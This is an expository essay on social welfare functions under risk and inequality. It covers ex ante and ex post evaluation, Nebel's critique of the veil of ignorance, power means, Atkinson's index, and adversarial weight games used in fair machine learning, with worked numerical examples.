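### Before and after the facts are in

According to Mongin and Pivato, Rawls and his critics in the 1970s considered only a chooser's uncertainty about who she would turn out to be. But a planner who knows who everyone is may still not know whether there will be a recession. She can apply a welfare function to a risky policy in two ways. To evaluate the policy *ex ante*, she calculates each person's expected utility and applies the welfare function to those expectations. To evaluate it *ex post*, she applies the welfare function to the utility vector in each possible state of the world, then takes the expected value of the results.

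Both methods give the same answer with the utilitarian average, because it doesn't matter whether one averages over people or over states first, but they can give different answers with the minimum. In Mongin and Pivato's example, the first of two people might suffer a misfortune, such as illness or job loss, and the government can insure her or do nothing. The numbers are changes in money from the present, which we can treat as utilities.

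| | Bad state (chance 3/10) | Good state (chance 7/10) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance: first person | −1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| No insurance: second person | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Insurance: first person | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Insurance: second person | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ex ante, the lowest expectation is 2.5 without insurance and 2 with it, so the planner does not provide the insurance. Ex post, the expected minimum is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.45 without insurance and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.70 with it, so she provides it. The two methods lead to different choices whenever the chance of the bad state is between 1/5 and 2/5. For a planner who instead uses Gini weights of ¾ and ¼, the range is about 0.31 to 0.42.

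Under ex ante evaluation, the adversary has to choose one weight vector for all states, while under ex post evaluation he chooses after seeing which state occurs. Without insurance, he would then put all the weight on the first person in the bad state and on the second person in the good one. Waiting can only help him, so the ex post value is never higher than the ex ante value. Mongin and Pivato prove this by rewriting both methods as worst cases over weights on person-state pairs. The ex post set of weights contains the ex ante set, so ex post evaluation is the more egalitarian of the two when policies are compared with one that gives everyone the same amount in every state.

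Gajdos and Maurin show how the same issue arises in trade policy. Without trade, workers in two equally large sectors earn $1,000 a month whatever happens. If the government allows trade, workers in one sector will earn $1,500 when foreign demand is strong and $600 when it is weak, while the others still earn $1,000. Gajdos and Maurin don't specify the probabilities, but suppose strong and weak demand are equally likely and the planner applies the Gini weights of ¾ and ¼ to wages. Ex ante, the expected wages under trade are $1,000 and $1,050, so trade is worth $1,012.50. This is more than the $1,000 without trade, so she allows it. Ex post, trade is worth $1,125 when demand is strong and $700 when it is weak, which averages $912.50, so she forbids it.

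Suppose a planner respects both points of view. She ranks each person's prospects in the same way, regardless of what the others have. She also ranks the distributions in each state in the same way, regardless of what would have happened in other states. Mongin and Pivato prove that if her ranking is also continuous and favours more for anyone in any state, she must rank by a weighted sum with fixed weights. If she treats people alike as well, she must be a utilitarian.

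A non-utilitarian therefore has to choose between the two methods, but an example by Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler makes both look inadequate. In the example, two people face two equally likely states.

- Under policy X, both get 0 in one state and both get 1 in the other.
- Under policy Y, one person gets 1 and the other gets 0, and the state decides who gets which.
- Under policy Z, the first person gets 1 and the second gets 0 in both states.

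X seems better than Y because nobody ends up worse off than anybody else. Y seems better than Z because each person at least has a chance, which was Diamond's point about tossing a coin. But if the planner uses the minimum ex ante, the values of X, Y and Z are ½, ½ and 0, so she ranks X and Y equally. If she uses it ex post, the values are ½, 0 and 0, so she ranks Y and Z equally. Other impartial welfare functions produce the same ties, because X and Y give people the same individual prospects, and Y and Z give the same results except for who gets which outcome.

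### Nebel's objection

Buchak's 2017 argument covers only societies whose utilities are certain. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, extends it to risky policies and argues that reasoning from behind the veil then leads to bad choices.

At first, Buchak's theory seems to handle risk well. Suppose two people can either have 3 each for certain or toss a fair coin for (8, 0) or (0, 8). With Gini weights of ¾ and ¼, either result of the toss is worth 2 and the certain result is worth 3. But if both people maximise expected utility, they prefer the coin, which has an expected value of 4 for each of them. A planner who uses the Gini weights must then either overrule them both or accept a distribution that is worse by those weights. If the two people instead weight risks by r(p) = p², the coin is worth only 2 to each of them, so they agree with the planner.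 A utilitarian planner would now disagree with them, because (8, 0) and (0, 8) both have a higher average than (3, 3), but neither person wants to toss the coin.

Nebel shows that this agreement can fail when policies are risky. He relies on two principles. Under *unanimity*, we should choose one policy over another if everyone would rationally prefer it, given the same probabilities and the same reasonable attitude to risk. Under *statewise dominance*, we should choose one policy over another if it leads to a better distribution in every state. His examples have two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states. Everyone, including the planner, has the risk function p², so the worse of two equally likely results always has a weight of ¾.

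| Policy | Cat, Dan in state 1 | Cat, Dan in state 2 | Worth to Cat, to Dan | Gini value in state 1, state 2 | Ex post | Ex ante | Behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38, 26 | 32, 32 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39, 29 | 29, 39 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32, 32 | 26, 38 | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

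Suppose the planner evaluates policies ex post and weights risks to society as a cautious person weights her own. She prefers C to D, by 32 to 31.5, because C is worth the same in both states and D is not. But Cat and Dan both prefer D, whatever their attitudes to risk, because it gives each a better set of equally likely results. The planner is avoiding a risk that no individual runs. An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself might accept this. It is harder for Buchak to accept, because she holds that only individuals' interests matter and that policies must be justifiable to each person.

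Suppose instead that the planner evaluates policies ex ante, applying the Gini weights to what each policy is worth to Cat and to Dan. Her preferences then respect unanimity, but she prefers E to D, by 32 to 31.5, although D leads to a better distribution in both states. Nebel imagines that she could find out the state by looking under a napkin. She would choose D whatever she saw, so by her own standard she ought not to look, even though the information is free.

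Someone behind the veil, however, doesn't know who she is or which state will occur. Ex ante evaluation deals with her ignorance of the state first and then with her ignorance of her identity, and ex post evaluation does the reverse. Nebel sees no reason for her to prefer either order. She faces four equally likely possibilities, such as being Cat in state 1, and she should apply her risk function to all four at once instead of using either method. From worst to best, their weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16.

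This now sensibly ranks D above both C and E. But it also ranks F, at 31, above C and E, which are worth 30 each, even though Cat and Dan both prefer E to F, and C leads to a better distribution than F in both states. The veil therefore violates both principles, while each of the other methods violates only one. The chooser behind the veil is also indifferent between X, Y and Z, the three policies in the example of Ben-Porath and his colleagues, because each gives her an even chance of getting 1 or 0 and she knows nothing else about them.

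The problem comes from giving up separability, not from the particular numbers, as a comparison that already caused difficulties for the Gini function shows. The standard function ranks (2, 5, 9) above (3, 3, 9), but (3, 3, 1) above (2, 5, 1). Suppose two policies depend on the toss of a fair coin. The first gives (2, 5, 9) on heads and (3, 3, 1) on tails, while the second gives (3, 3, 9) on heads and (2, 5, 1) on tails. By this ranking, the first policy leads to the better distribution whichever way the coin lands. Yet each person faces the same chances under both policies. The first person, for instance, has an even chance of 2 or 3. Behind the veil the policies are indistinguishable, because they offer the same six utilities with the same chances.

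So even a defender of the Gini function who abandons the veil can't keep both principles, at least if unanimity also requires indifference between two policies whenever everyone is indifferent between them. He must sometimes overrule people or choose a policy that is sure to turn out worse. The same is true for defenders of any rule that isn't separable, including the minimum and the mixture. Nebel thinks it may be reasonable to reject one of his principles but finds it hard to reject both. He doesn't claim to have refuted the Gini function or risk-weighted expected utility, but he concludes that people who like either of them should not appeal to the veil.

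In *Relative Priority* (2023), Buchak again considers only societies with fixed utilities. She accepts that a complete theory of how to combine people's good must deal with risk, but thinks the fixed case is more fundamental. But the argument from the veil already treats a fixed society as a gamble, so the method for risky policies can't easily be postponed. It is hard to see why the chooser should use her risk function when she doesn't know who she is and put it aside when she doesn't know whether there will be a recession. *Relative Priority* does offer a defence of the Gini function that involves no ignorance or risk and that Nebel's objection doesn't reach. Buchak compares a society to a chain, whose strength may depend most on its weakest links although nobody thinks that differences between links are bad in themselves.

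### Averaging the two methods

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed combining the two evaluations. If the planner uses the minimum and averages the ex ante and ex post values, X is worth ½, Y ¼ and Z 0, which is the ranking that seemed right. With Gini weights of ¾ and ¼, the values are ½, 3/8 and ¼, so the ranking is the same.

Gajdos and Maurin give a more general argument for compromise. They require the planner to rank one policy at least as high as another if each person's prospects and the distribution in every state are at least as good under the first, and strictly higher if any of these comparisons is strict. Together with scale invariance and a few other conditions, this implies that the value of a policy lies strictly between its ex ante and ex post values whenever these differ. The planner may still give more weight to the ex ante value for some policies and to the ex post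 value for others. Mongin and Pivato get fixed weights by also requiring her overall ranking to satisfy the six axioms behind the worst-case theorem. They think a mixture of this kind is the best way to apply Rawls's principle to risky policies. They consider the apparent egalitarian advantage of ex post evaluation misleading, because we should judge a person's misfortune in one state in light of what she would have in others and what other people have.

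The compromise still conflicts with Nebel's principles. If the two people facing the coin toss between (8, 0) and (0, 8) maximise expected utility, then with Gini weights of ¾ and ¼ the toss is worth 4 ex ante and 2 ex post, so a planner who gives each method half the weight values it at 3. She therefore prefers a policy that gives both people 3.5 for certain, even though each of them would rather have the toss. She also prefers the toss to a policy that gives both of them 2.5 for certain, even though the toss is sure to lead to a distribution that she considers worse. A defender can say that she cares about both fair prospects and fair results, and that anyone who cares about two things will sometimes trade some of one for the other. This is a reasonable view of fairness, but it isn't derived from the veil of ignorance.

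The adversary doesn't give us a reason for the compromise either. Mongin and Pivato prove that the compromise is itself a worst-case value, over a set of weights on people and states that lies between the ex ante set and the ex post set. The adversary would have to fix half of his weights before learning the state and the other half afterwards. We can write down such a game, but it is hard to think of any uncertainty a planner might have that would put her in that game.

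## Power means and concave payoffs

A Gini function weights people by their rank. A power mean makes an extra unit count for more the less utility a person already has, whoever else is above or below her. For positive utilities and a number p no greater than 1, the power mean of a society is

Mₚ(s) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

For example, with p = ½, we average the square roots of the utilities in A = (1, 4, 16) to get (1 + 2 + 4)/3 = 7/3, then square the result to get about 5.44. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, the value approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n utilities). As p approaches −∞, the value approaches the smallest utility.

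| p | Name | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 7 | 5.33 |
| ½ | – | 5.44 | 4.91 |
| 0 | Geometric mean (Nash welfare) | 4 | 4.48 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 2.29 | 3.70 |
| −10 | – | 1.12 | 2.23 |
| limit | Minimum | 1 | 2 |

A and B tie when p is about 0.255, and the planner prefers B for any lower p. If one person has r times the utility of another, a small gain to the worse-off person counts r^(1−p) times as much as an equal gain to the better-off one. The best-off person in A has 16 times the utility of the worst-off, so a small gain to the worst-off counts 4 times as much as one to the best-off when p is ½, 16 times as much when p is 0, and 256 times as much when p is −1. The middle person also has priority over the best-off, which she does not have under the mixture rule.

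### Where the powers come from

Heidari and colleagues list the axioms behind the power-mean family. If there are at least three people, a continuous ranking that satisfies monotonicity, anonymity and separability must order outcomes by a sum g(s₁) + … + g(sₙ), where g is the same increasing function for everyone. Scale invariance then determines the shape of g. This result goes back to Gérard Debreu and William Gorman.

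If g is smooth, the ratio of its slopes at 1 and 4 determines how much the planner would take from someone at 4 to give a little to someone at 1. Scale invariance requires this ratio to be the same at 10 and 40, or at 100 and 400. Multiplying a person's utility s by any given positive number must therefore change the slope by a factor that doesn't depend on where she starts, and only slopes proportional to some power of s have this property. If we write that power as p − 1, g is sᵖ when p is positive, the logarithm of s when p is 0, and −sᵖ when p is negative, apart from constants that don't affect the ranking.

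The conditions so far allow p = 2, which gives (1, 9) a value of 6.4, more than its average of 5. The Pigou–Dalton principle excludes such cases, requiring p to be at most 1 on its weak reading and less than 1 on its strict reading. To turn the ranking into a mean, *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* adds two conventions: a society where everyone has 1 is worth 1, and doubling every utility doubles the value.

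Power means other than the average and the minimum require a utility scale with a meaningful zero. When p is 0 or negative, one person with zero utility makes social welfare zero (taking the limit), however well off the others are, and utilities can't be negative.

### Atkinson's index

Economists know the family best from work on income inequality. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, asked what income, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. If we read A as a list of incomes and take p = 0, the answer is 4. The average is 7, so society could do just as well with 4/7 of its total income if that income were shared equally. Atkinson's index is the remaining share, 3/7 or about 0.43. In general, the index is one minus the ratio of the power mean to the average. Economists write ε for 1 − p and call it inequality aversion.

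Atkinson suggested choosing ε by imagining that money is carried from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and asking how much loss would be acceptable. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, works through the case where one person has twice the other's income. If ε is 1, taking a dollar from the richer person is worthwhile as long as at least 50 cents reach the poorer one. If ε is 0.2, at least 87 cents must reach them. Welfare is average income times one minus Atkinson's inequality index, so if the index rises from 0.25 to 0.30, average income has to rise by about 7 per cent to compensate.

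When a power mean is applied to incomes, a p below 1 may reflect only the utilitarian's point that an extra dollar adds less to the well-being of the rich. It may also express the priority view, on which well-being itself matters more when it goes to people who have little of it. Araar and Duclos point out that Amartya Sen allowed both readings. When the numbers are already utilities, only the second reading is possible, and a utilitarian has to reject every p except 1.

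### Why no weight set will do

Suppose the adversary picks a weight vector from some set W, and everyone in a society gains c. The weights in each vector add up to one, so every weighted average rises by c, and so does the lowest of them, which is the worst-case value. The geometric mean is not a worst-case value of this kind, because it does not always rise by c. The geometric mean of (1, 9) is 3, and when both people gain ten it rises to √209, or about 14.46, rather than 13.

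No fixed set of weights W can match the geometric mean's ranking of societies, even if the numbers are allowed to differ. The geometric mean ranks societies as the product does, so it puts B above A, but it puts A above B if everyone in both societies has ten more. A worst case over a fixed set of weights cannot reverse its ranking in this way.

The argument extends to every p below 1, but not to the minimum, which is the limit as p goes to minus infinity. If everyone gains the same large amount, their utilities become nearly equal in proportion, and the power mean comes very close to the average. For example, adding 1000 to both utilities in (1, 9) gives (1001, 1009), which has a geometric mean of 1004.99 and an average of 1005. If a power mean always rose by exactly what everyone gained, it would have to equal the average before the gain too. But when p is below 1, the power mean is lower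 than the average whenever people's utilities differ. The argument doesn't apply to the minimum because in (1, 9) it stays 4 below the average however much both people gain.

Translation invariance (A5) also fails for the power functions that Kenneth Arrow and Sidney Alexander proposed in the 1970s as a milder alternative to maximin. For p up to 1, these functions satisfy the other five axioms behind Mongin and Pivato's worst-case theorem. Mongin and Pivato take the failure to mean that power functions focus on absolute deprivation. A gap of 8 between two people matters much more when one of them has 1 than when she has 1001. They also complain that Arrow's proposal lacked an axiomatic basis, but the theorem of Debreu and Gorman provides one. That theorem differs from Mongin and Pivato's mainly in requiring separability instead of translation invariance.

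The obstacle is that the weights must add up to one. For three people, an adversary who could use any positive coefficients whose product is at least 1/27 would produce the geometric mean. In A, his best choice would be 4/3, 1/3 and 1/12, which gives 4/3 + 4/3 + 4/3 = 4. But these coefficients add up to 1.75, so they can't be the planner's chances of being each person, or each group's share of the population. Another approach is to keep the sum at one and penalize the adversary for distorting the weights.

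### Changing what the planner receives

Cousins keeps the same adversary but changes the planner's payoff. If the planner turns out to be a person with utility s, she receives g(s), where g is the function that the axioms produced, such as the square root or the logarithm. For p below 1, g is strictly concave, so each further unit of utility adds less to her payoff than the one before. Her expected payoff is w₁g(s₁) + … + wₙg(sₙ), and the adversary makes this as low as he can.

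We can turn her expected payoff back into units of utility, as we did by squaring 7/3. This doesn't change the order of any two options, so she picks the society with the highest value of

the minimum of (w₁s₁ᵖ + … + wₙsₙᵖ)^(1/p) over all w in W.

For p = 0, her worst-case payoff is the logarithm of the lowest weighted geometric mean. Cousins's theorem mistakenly has the exponential instead of the logarithm. In a companion theorem, her payoff is the weighted power mean itself, which leads to the same choice of society.

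The two versions can lead to different choices when the planner can gamble on which society comes about. Suppose she can have A for certain or toss a fair coin between (1, 1, 1) and (9, 9, 9), with p = 0 and equal weights. If her payoff is the geometric mean, the coin toss has an expected payoff of 5 and A has a payoff of 4, so she tosses the coin. If her payoff is the average logarithm of utility, the coin toss is equivalent to a certain geometric mean of 3, so she takes A. The choice of payoff therefore involves a judgment about risks to society as a whole, as well as one about inequality.

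In both versions, the power mean's aversion to inequality comes from the payoff we chose, not from the adversary. The planner maximises a power mean even if W contains only the equal weights. Cousins acknowledges that these results must start from a payoff that already resembles the power mean.

The adversary adds caution about the weights, which can combine with concave payoffs to change the planner's choice. Suppose everyone's weight must be at least 1/6. The planner still picks A if she faces the adversary with ordinary payoffs, and also if she has square-root payoffs and equal weights. With both square-root payoffs and the adversary, A is worth 2.78 and B is worth 3.30, so she picks B.

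### Three stories about the payoff

Cousins offers three explanations for why the planner's payoff might be concave. One is that the planner will live a single life in the society and is averse to risk. Heidari and colleagues use the power functions this way. They take the benefit that a predictive model gives each person, such as a predicted salary, raise it to a power between 0 and 1 to get a utility, and average the utilities. This is sensible when the numbers being transformed are salaries, but more awkward when they are already utilities. If they are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, they already reflect the planner's attitude to risk, and transforming them further would count it twice. If they measure well-being in some other way, the transformation may turn them into von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but then she is Harsanyi's observer again, averaging numbers that are not amounts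 of well-being. Either way, p describes her attitude to risk, and a less risk-averse planner would have a higher p even if she had the same view of what people are owed.

Alternatively, the planner may be an altruist who cares about the groups in her society, while the adversary changes how large they are. This makes sense of the game, but her payoff is now a welfare function. Someone who already accepts the geometric mean can learn from the game how to apply it cautiously when she isn't sure of the groups' sizes, but the game gives no one else a reason to accept it.

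In the last story, the planner lives every life in the society, and Cousins says she will therefore want it to be just and equitable, but this doesn't seem to follow. She faces no risk, because she is certain to live all three lives in A, and she might think that the life at 16 makes up for the one at 1. She would need a concave payoff only if she thought that good lives can't fully compensate for bad ones, which is close to the moral view that a power mean already expresses.

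### Ranks and powers together

A planner can combine a concave payoff with the game behind the Gini function, in which the adversary assigns a known list of weights. A higher utility always brings a higher payoff, so he still gives larger weights to worse-off people, and the result is a weighted power mean with Gini weights. For p = ½ and the weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the value of A is

((5 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 4)/9)² ≈ 2.78,

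and the value of B is 3.48. The standard Gini function separated them by only 0.11. This class contains all the Gini functions (p = 1) and all the power means (equal weights).

Araar and Duclos studied a large part of the class in 2001, and they credit a more general form to a 1981 article by Berrebi and Silber, although Cousins presents the class as new and says that it has no known axiomatic characterisation. Araar and Duclos also gave axioms for their part, which applies the Donaldson–Weymark weights to an increasing function of income. They require that the inequality index derived from the rule depend only on relative incomes and never rise when income moves from a richer person to a poorer one. The function must then be a power or a logarithm.

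Other economists have characterised broader classes of this kind. Chew and Epstein (1989) gave axioms for a large class of means that depend on rank, including some used to measure inequality. Ebert, in *Social welfare, inequality, and poverty when needs differ*, lets each rank have its own weight and applies the same increasing function to everyone's income. His main condition is that income differences must compare the same way at every rank. If going from 4 to 6 matters more than going from 9 to 12 for someone near the bottom, it must also matter more for someone near the top, as long as nobody's rank changes. Adding the usual invariance conditions leads to generalised versions of Atkinson's measure.

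Cousins is right that imposing the Gini axioms and the power-mean axioms together doesn't yield the class, because only the average and the minimum belong to both families. Deriving the class requires keeping scale invariance, dropping translation invariance, and weakening separability so that it applies to ranks instead of people.

With positive utilities, p no greater than 1 and weights that fall from the worst-off person to the best-off, these rules satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, because the person who receives a transfer has both the larger weight and the steeper payoff. Sakamoto finds that they generally violate it once well-being can be negative, unless they are ordinary Gini functions. For example, suppose the weights are equal and we extend the square root to negative numbers, so that −16 has a payoff of −4 and −4 has a payoff of −2. Two people at −16 and −4 then have a total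 payoff of −6. A transfer that leaves both at −10 lowers the total to −6.32, so under this rule, reducing inequality between the two people who need help most makes the outcome worse.

### An adversary who means well

So far the planner's own payoff has had to contain the power mean. Cousins also tries to remove this requirement by letting the planner care only about the utility she ends up with, and making the adversary's payoff the power mean of the society she builds. He assigns the weights after she has built the society, so they can't change his payoff. But he can announce in advance how he will assign them in each possible society, which gives her a selfish reason to build one with a high power mean.

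For positive p, when the adversary counts everyone equally, Cousins has him announce weights proportional to sᵢ^(p−1). The weights must add up to one, so he has to divide each sᵢ^(p−1) by their total, which differs from one society to another. The theorem leaves out this division. Without it, the planner's payoff would be the sum of the p-th powers, because sᵢ^(p−1) times sᵢ is sᵢᵖ, and she would pick the society with the highest power mean.

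A small example shows that the mistake matters. Let p be ½, and let the planner choose between (4, ¼) and (1.1, 1.1). In the first society, the announced weights are in the proportion ½ to 2, so they are 0.2 and 0.8, and she receives

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × ¼ = 1.

She receives 1.1 in the second whatever the weights are, so she picks it. But the power mean is 1.56 for the first and 1.1 for the second, and the adversary wanted her to pick the first.

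The adversary can repair his strategy by announcing, for each society, weights whose weighted average equals its power mean. For (4, ¼) these are 0.35 and 0.65, which give 1.4 + 0.1625 = 1.5625. Suitable weights always exist because a power mean lies between the lowest and highest utilities. The planner then receives the power mean of the society she builds, so she builds the one with the highest power mean. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, and no other outcome would be better for the adversary. The repair also removes the need for the lower limit on utilities that Cousins assumes when p is 0 or negative.

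So his conclusion survives, but the repaired argument is far too general, because it works for any rule that values each society somewhere between its lowest and its highest utility. An adversary who wanted the planner to maximise the highest utility could get her to do so by announcing that he will always make her the best-off person. He could enforce the geometric mean, the median or any Gini function just as easily. The game itself does not favour the power mean either. Because the adversary's weights never affect his own payoff, he loses nothing by announcing that he will always make the planner the worst-off person. If she responds by maximising the minimum utility, their strategies also form an equilibrium.

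Cousins compares the game to representative government, where voters give self-interested leaders a reason to plan for everyone, although he sees no direct technical connection. The comparison suits the result quite well, because voters can sometimes get what they already want from selfish politicians but must work out what to want in some other way.

### Harms

When the numbers measure harms, the planner wants a low value and the adversary looks for the highest weighted average. The useful power means are then those with p of at least 1, which make the payoff convex. When p is above 1, each further unit of harm counts for more than the one before. With p = 1 the planner judges a policy by its average harm, and as p grows without limit her measure approaches the largest harm that anyone suffers. Suppose one policy causes harms of (0, 0, 6) and another causes (3, 3, 3). Their average harms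 are 2 and 3, so with p = 1 she prefers the first. With p = 2 their power means are 3.46 and 3, so she prefers the second.

The impossibility argument also applies to power means. If everyone suffers ten more, a worst case over weights rises by ten, but the power mean of (0, 0, 6) with p = 2 rises by only 8.87, from 3.46 to 12.33. Again, the only power means that can be written as a worst case over weights are the average and the maximum.

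A planner can't switch between the two descriptions just by measuring how far each person falls short of some ideal, because the choice of ideal can decide the result. With p = 2 and an ideal utility of 20, the shortfalls are (19, 16, 4) in A and (18, 15, 11) in B, and A has less harm (14.53 versus 14.94). If the ideal is 16 instead, the shortfalls are (15, 12, 0) and (14, 11, 7), and B has slightly less harm (11.05 versus 11.09).

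Harms do have one practical advantage over utilities, which matters to Cousins because a learning system has only estimates to work with. If each person's estimated harm is within 0.01 of the true value, a power mean of those harms with p of at least 1 is also within 0.01 of its true value. There is no such guarantee for utilities close to zero. Changing (0, 16) to (0.01, 16), for example, raises the geometric mean from 0 to 0.4.

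## Power means when distorting the weights has a price

The coefficients that produced A's geometric mean, 4/3, 1/3 and 1/12, sum to 7/4. Dividing them by this sum gives 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21, which add up to one and can serve as weights. We can treat the factor 7/4 as a penalty on the adversary for using these unequal weights, since it raises the planner's payoff by 75 per cent.

In this version of the game, the planner knows the true shares w, which are 1/3 each in A. The adversary may pick any weight vector π. The planner receives the weighted average π·s times a factor that is 1 when π equals w and grows as π moves away from w. The adversary gains by moving weight towards the worst-off person only while the weighted average falls proportionally faster than the factor rises.

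### The geometric mean

The price for the geometric mean uses *relative entropy*, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one weight vector is from another:

KL(w‖π) = w₁ ln(w₁/π₁) + … + wₙ ln(wₙ/πₙ).

Relative entropy is zero when π equals w and positive otherwise. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty* explains it as the average logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If we draw people at random according to the true shares w, it measures how strongly a typical draw supports w over π.

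If the price factor is e raised to this power, the planner's worst-case payoff is the geometric mean:

M₀(s; w) = the minimum over π of (π·s) × exp(KL(w‖π)).

The proof needs only that an arithmetic mean is never lower than the geometric mean of the same numbers. The weighted average π·s is the arithmetic mean, with weights w, of the numbers πᵢsᵢ/wᵢ, so it is at least as high as their geometric mean. The price factor is the geometric mean of the ratios wᵢ/πᵢ. Multiplying the two geometric means cancels these ratios and leaves the geometric mean of the utilities. The two sides are equal when πᵢsᵢ/wᵢ is the same for everyone, so the adversary's best weights are proportional to wᵢ/sᵢ.

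For A = (1, 4, 16), some of his options are:

| Weights π | Weighted average | Price factor | Planner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 4 | 1.26 | 5.04 |
| 16/21, 4/21, 1/21 | 16/7 | 7/4 | 4 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 | 7.23 | 8.53 |

In the last row, the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the worst-off person. This brings the weighted average close to 1, but once the penalty for distorting the weights is counted, the planner ends up with more than if he had left them alone. The penalty becomes infinite if anyone's weight falls to zero, so he never ignores anybody, however well off. The mixture rule also gives everyone some weight, but the planner has to choose the minimum herself.

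The price also lets this game avoid the impossibility result for fixed weight sets. If everyone in A gains 0.01, the weighted average under the adversary's weights rises by 0.01, and the price multiplies this by 7/4, so the geometric mean rises by about 0.0175. With a fixed weight set, the rise could only have been 0.01.

### Other powers

Each power mean with p below 1 has a price of its own. For p other than 0, define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1. Then

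Mₚ(s; w) = the minimum over π of (π·s) / M_q(π/w; w).

Here π/w is the list of ratios πᵢ/wᵢ, and the w after the semicolon means that each person's term is weighted by her true share. With these weights, the ratios have an arithmetic mean of 1. Since q is below 1, their power mean is at most 1, so dividing by it never lowers the planner's payoff.

The formula comes from the reverse Hölder inequality. For two lists of positive numbers x and y, the average of the products xᵢyᵢ is at least Mₚ(x; w) times M_q(y; w). If x is the list of utilities and y is the list of ratios, this average is π·s. The two sides are equal when the adversary's weights are proportional to wᵢsᵢ^(p−1).

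When p is −1, for example, q is ½. The worst weights for A are 256/273, 16/273 and 1/273, which give a weighted average of 16/13. Dividing this by the power mean of the ratios, 7/13, gives a value of 16/7, or 2.29, the harmonic mean of A. When p is ½, the worst weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which give a weighted average of 4. Multiplying this by the price factor, 49/36, gives a value of 5.44.

In this derivation, p determines the adversary's penalty for distorting the weights. For the weights (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), the penalty is a factor of 2 when p is 1, 1.5 when p is ½, 1.26 when p is 0, and 1.125 when p is −1. There is no penalty in the limit where the rule becomes the minimum. At p = 1, the factor is the largest of the ratios wᵢ/πᵢ, which is high enough that the adversary never gains by moving away from the true shares. A planner still has to choose p, and knowing the true shares doesn't help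 her choose it.

The price also repairs an argument in Cousins's *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*. When p is positive, the well-meaning adversary in that paper announces weights proportional to wᵢsᵢ^(p−1), and a hostile adversary who faces the price chooses the same weights. With p = ½ and these weights, the planner's payoff in (4, ¼) is only 1, so she wrongly prefers (1.1, 1.1). Multiplying by the price factor for those weights, 1.5625, would raise her payoff in (4, ¼) to 1.5625, which is that society's power mean, and she would choose correctly.

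For negative p, the price has a maximum. For n people with equal shares, it is n^(−1/p), reached when all the weight is on one person. Under the harmonic mean (p = −1), this is a factor of 3 for three people. If all utilities are positive, the adversary still gives everyone some weight, because putting a little weight on a better-off person lowers the price by a larger proportion than it raises the average.

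This ceiling limits how much errors in estimated utilities can change the power mean. For example, if each of three estimates is within 0.01 of the truth, the harmonic mean is within 0.03 of its true value. Cousins proves a bound of this kind for all negative p. When p is at least 0 but below 1, there is no ceiling, so a tiny error in a utility close to zero can cause a much larger error in the power mean.

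### Adding the price instead

A planner could also receive compensation that we add to the weighted average. Let θ be a positive number, measured in units of utility, and suppose that she receives

π·s + θ × KL(π‖w).

The order of π and w is now reversed. The adversary's best weights, which we can call π*, are proportional to wᵢe^(−sᵢ/θ), and her worst-case payoff is

−θ ln(w₁e^(−s₁/θ) + … + wₙe^(−sₙ/θ)).

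Writing out the logarithms shows why. For any π, her payoff equals this expression plus θ × KL(π‖π*), and the extra term is zero only if π = π*.

The result is an exponential welfare function. With θ = 10, A is worth 5.24 and B is worth 4.93, so she picks A. With θ = 1, distorting the weights carries a smaller penalty. A is then worth 2.05 and B is worth 3.05, so she picks B. The value approaches the average as θ grows and the minimum as θ shrinks.

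A worse-off person's priority depends on the gap between her and others. If one person has d more than another, a small gain to the worse-off one counts e^(d/θ) times as much as the same gain to the better-off one. In A, with θ = 10, the worst-off person's gains count about 4.5 times as much as the best-off person's. This ratio would stay the same if everyone had 1,000 more, whereas under the geometric mean it would fall from 16 to about 1.015. This rule is therefore translation invariant but not scale invariant, the reverse of a power mean.

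Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, applies the exponential function to the losses that a predictive model causes people. He interprets this as the choice of someone behind a relaxed veil of ignorance, who has an equal chance of being each person and a fixed degree of risk aversion λ, which corresponds to 1/θ. Each update to the model weights people in proportion to e raised to λ times their loss. An adversary trying to make the average loss high, subject to the additive price, would choose the same weights, although Rigobon contrasts his "pre-determined" weights with the ones an adversary chooses in other methods.

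He tested the function on five datasets, including arrest records from Broward County, Florida, where the task was to predict reoffending within two years. On these records, raising λ lowered the largest individual loss but raised the average loss. On three of the other datasets, the largest loss hardly improved. When he grouped the Florida records by race, the average loss and the worst group's loss both rose with λ, but the groups became more equal. So giving priority to the worst-off individuals can fail to help the worst-off group, even when it makes groups more equal.

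### Three ways to limit an adversary

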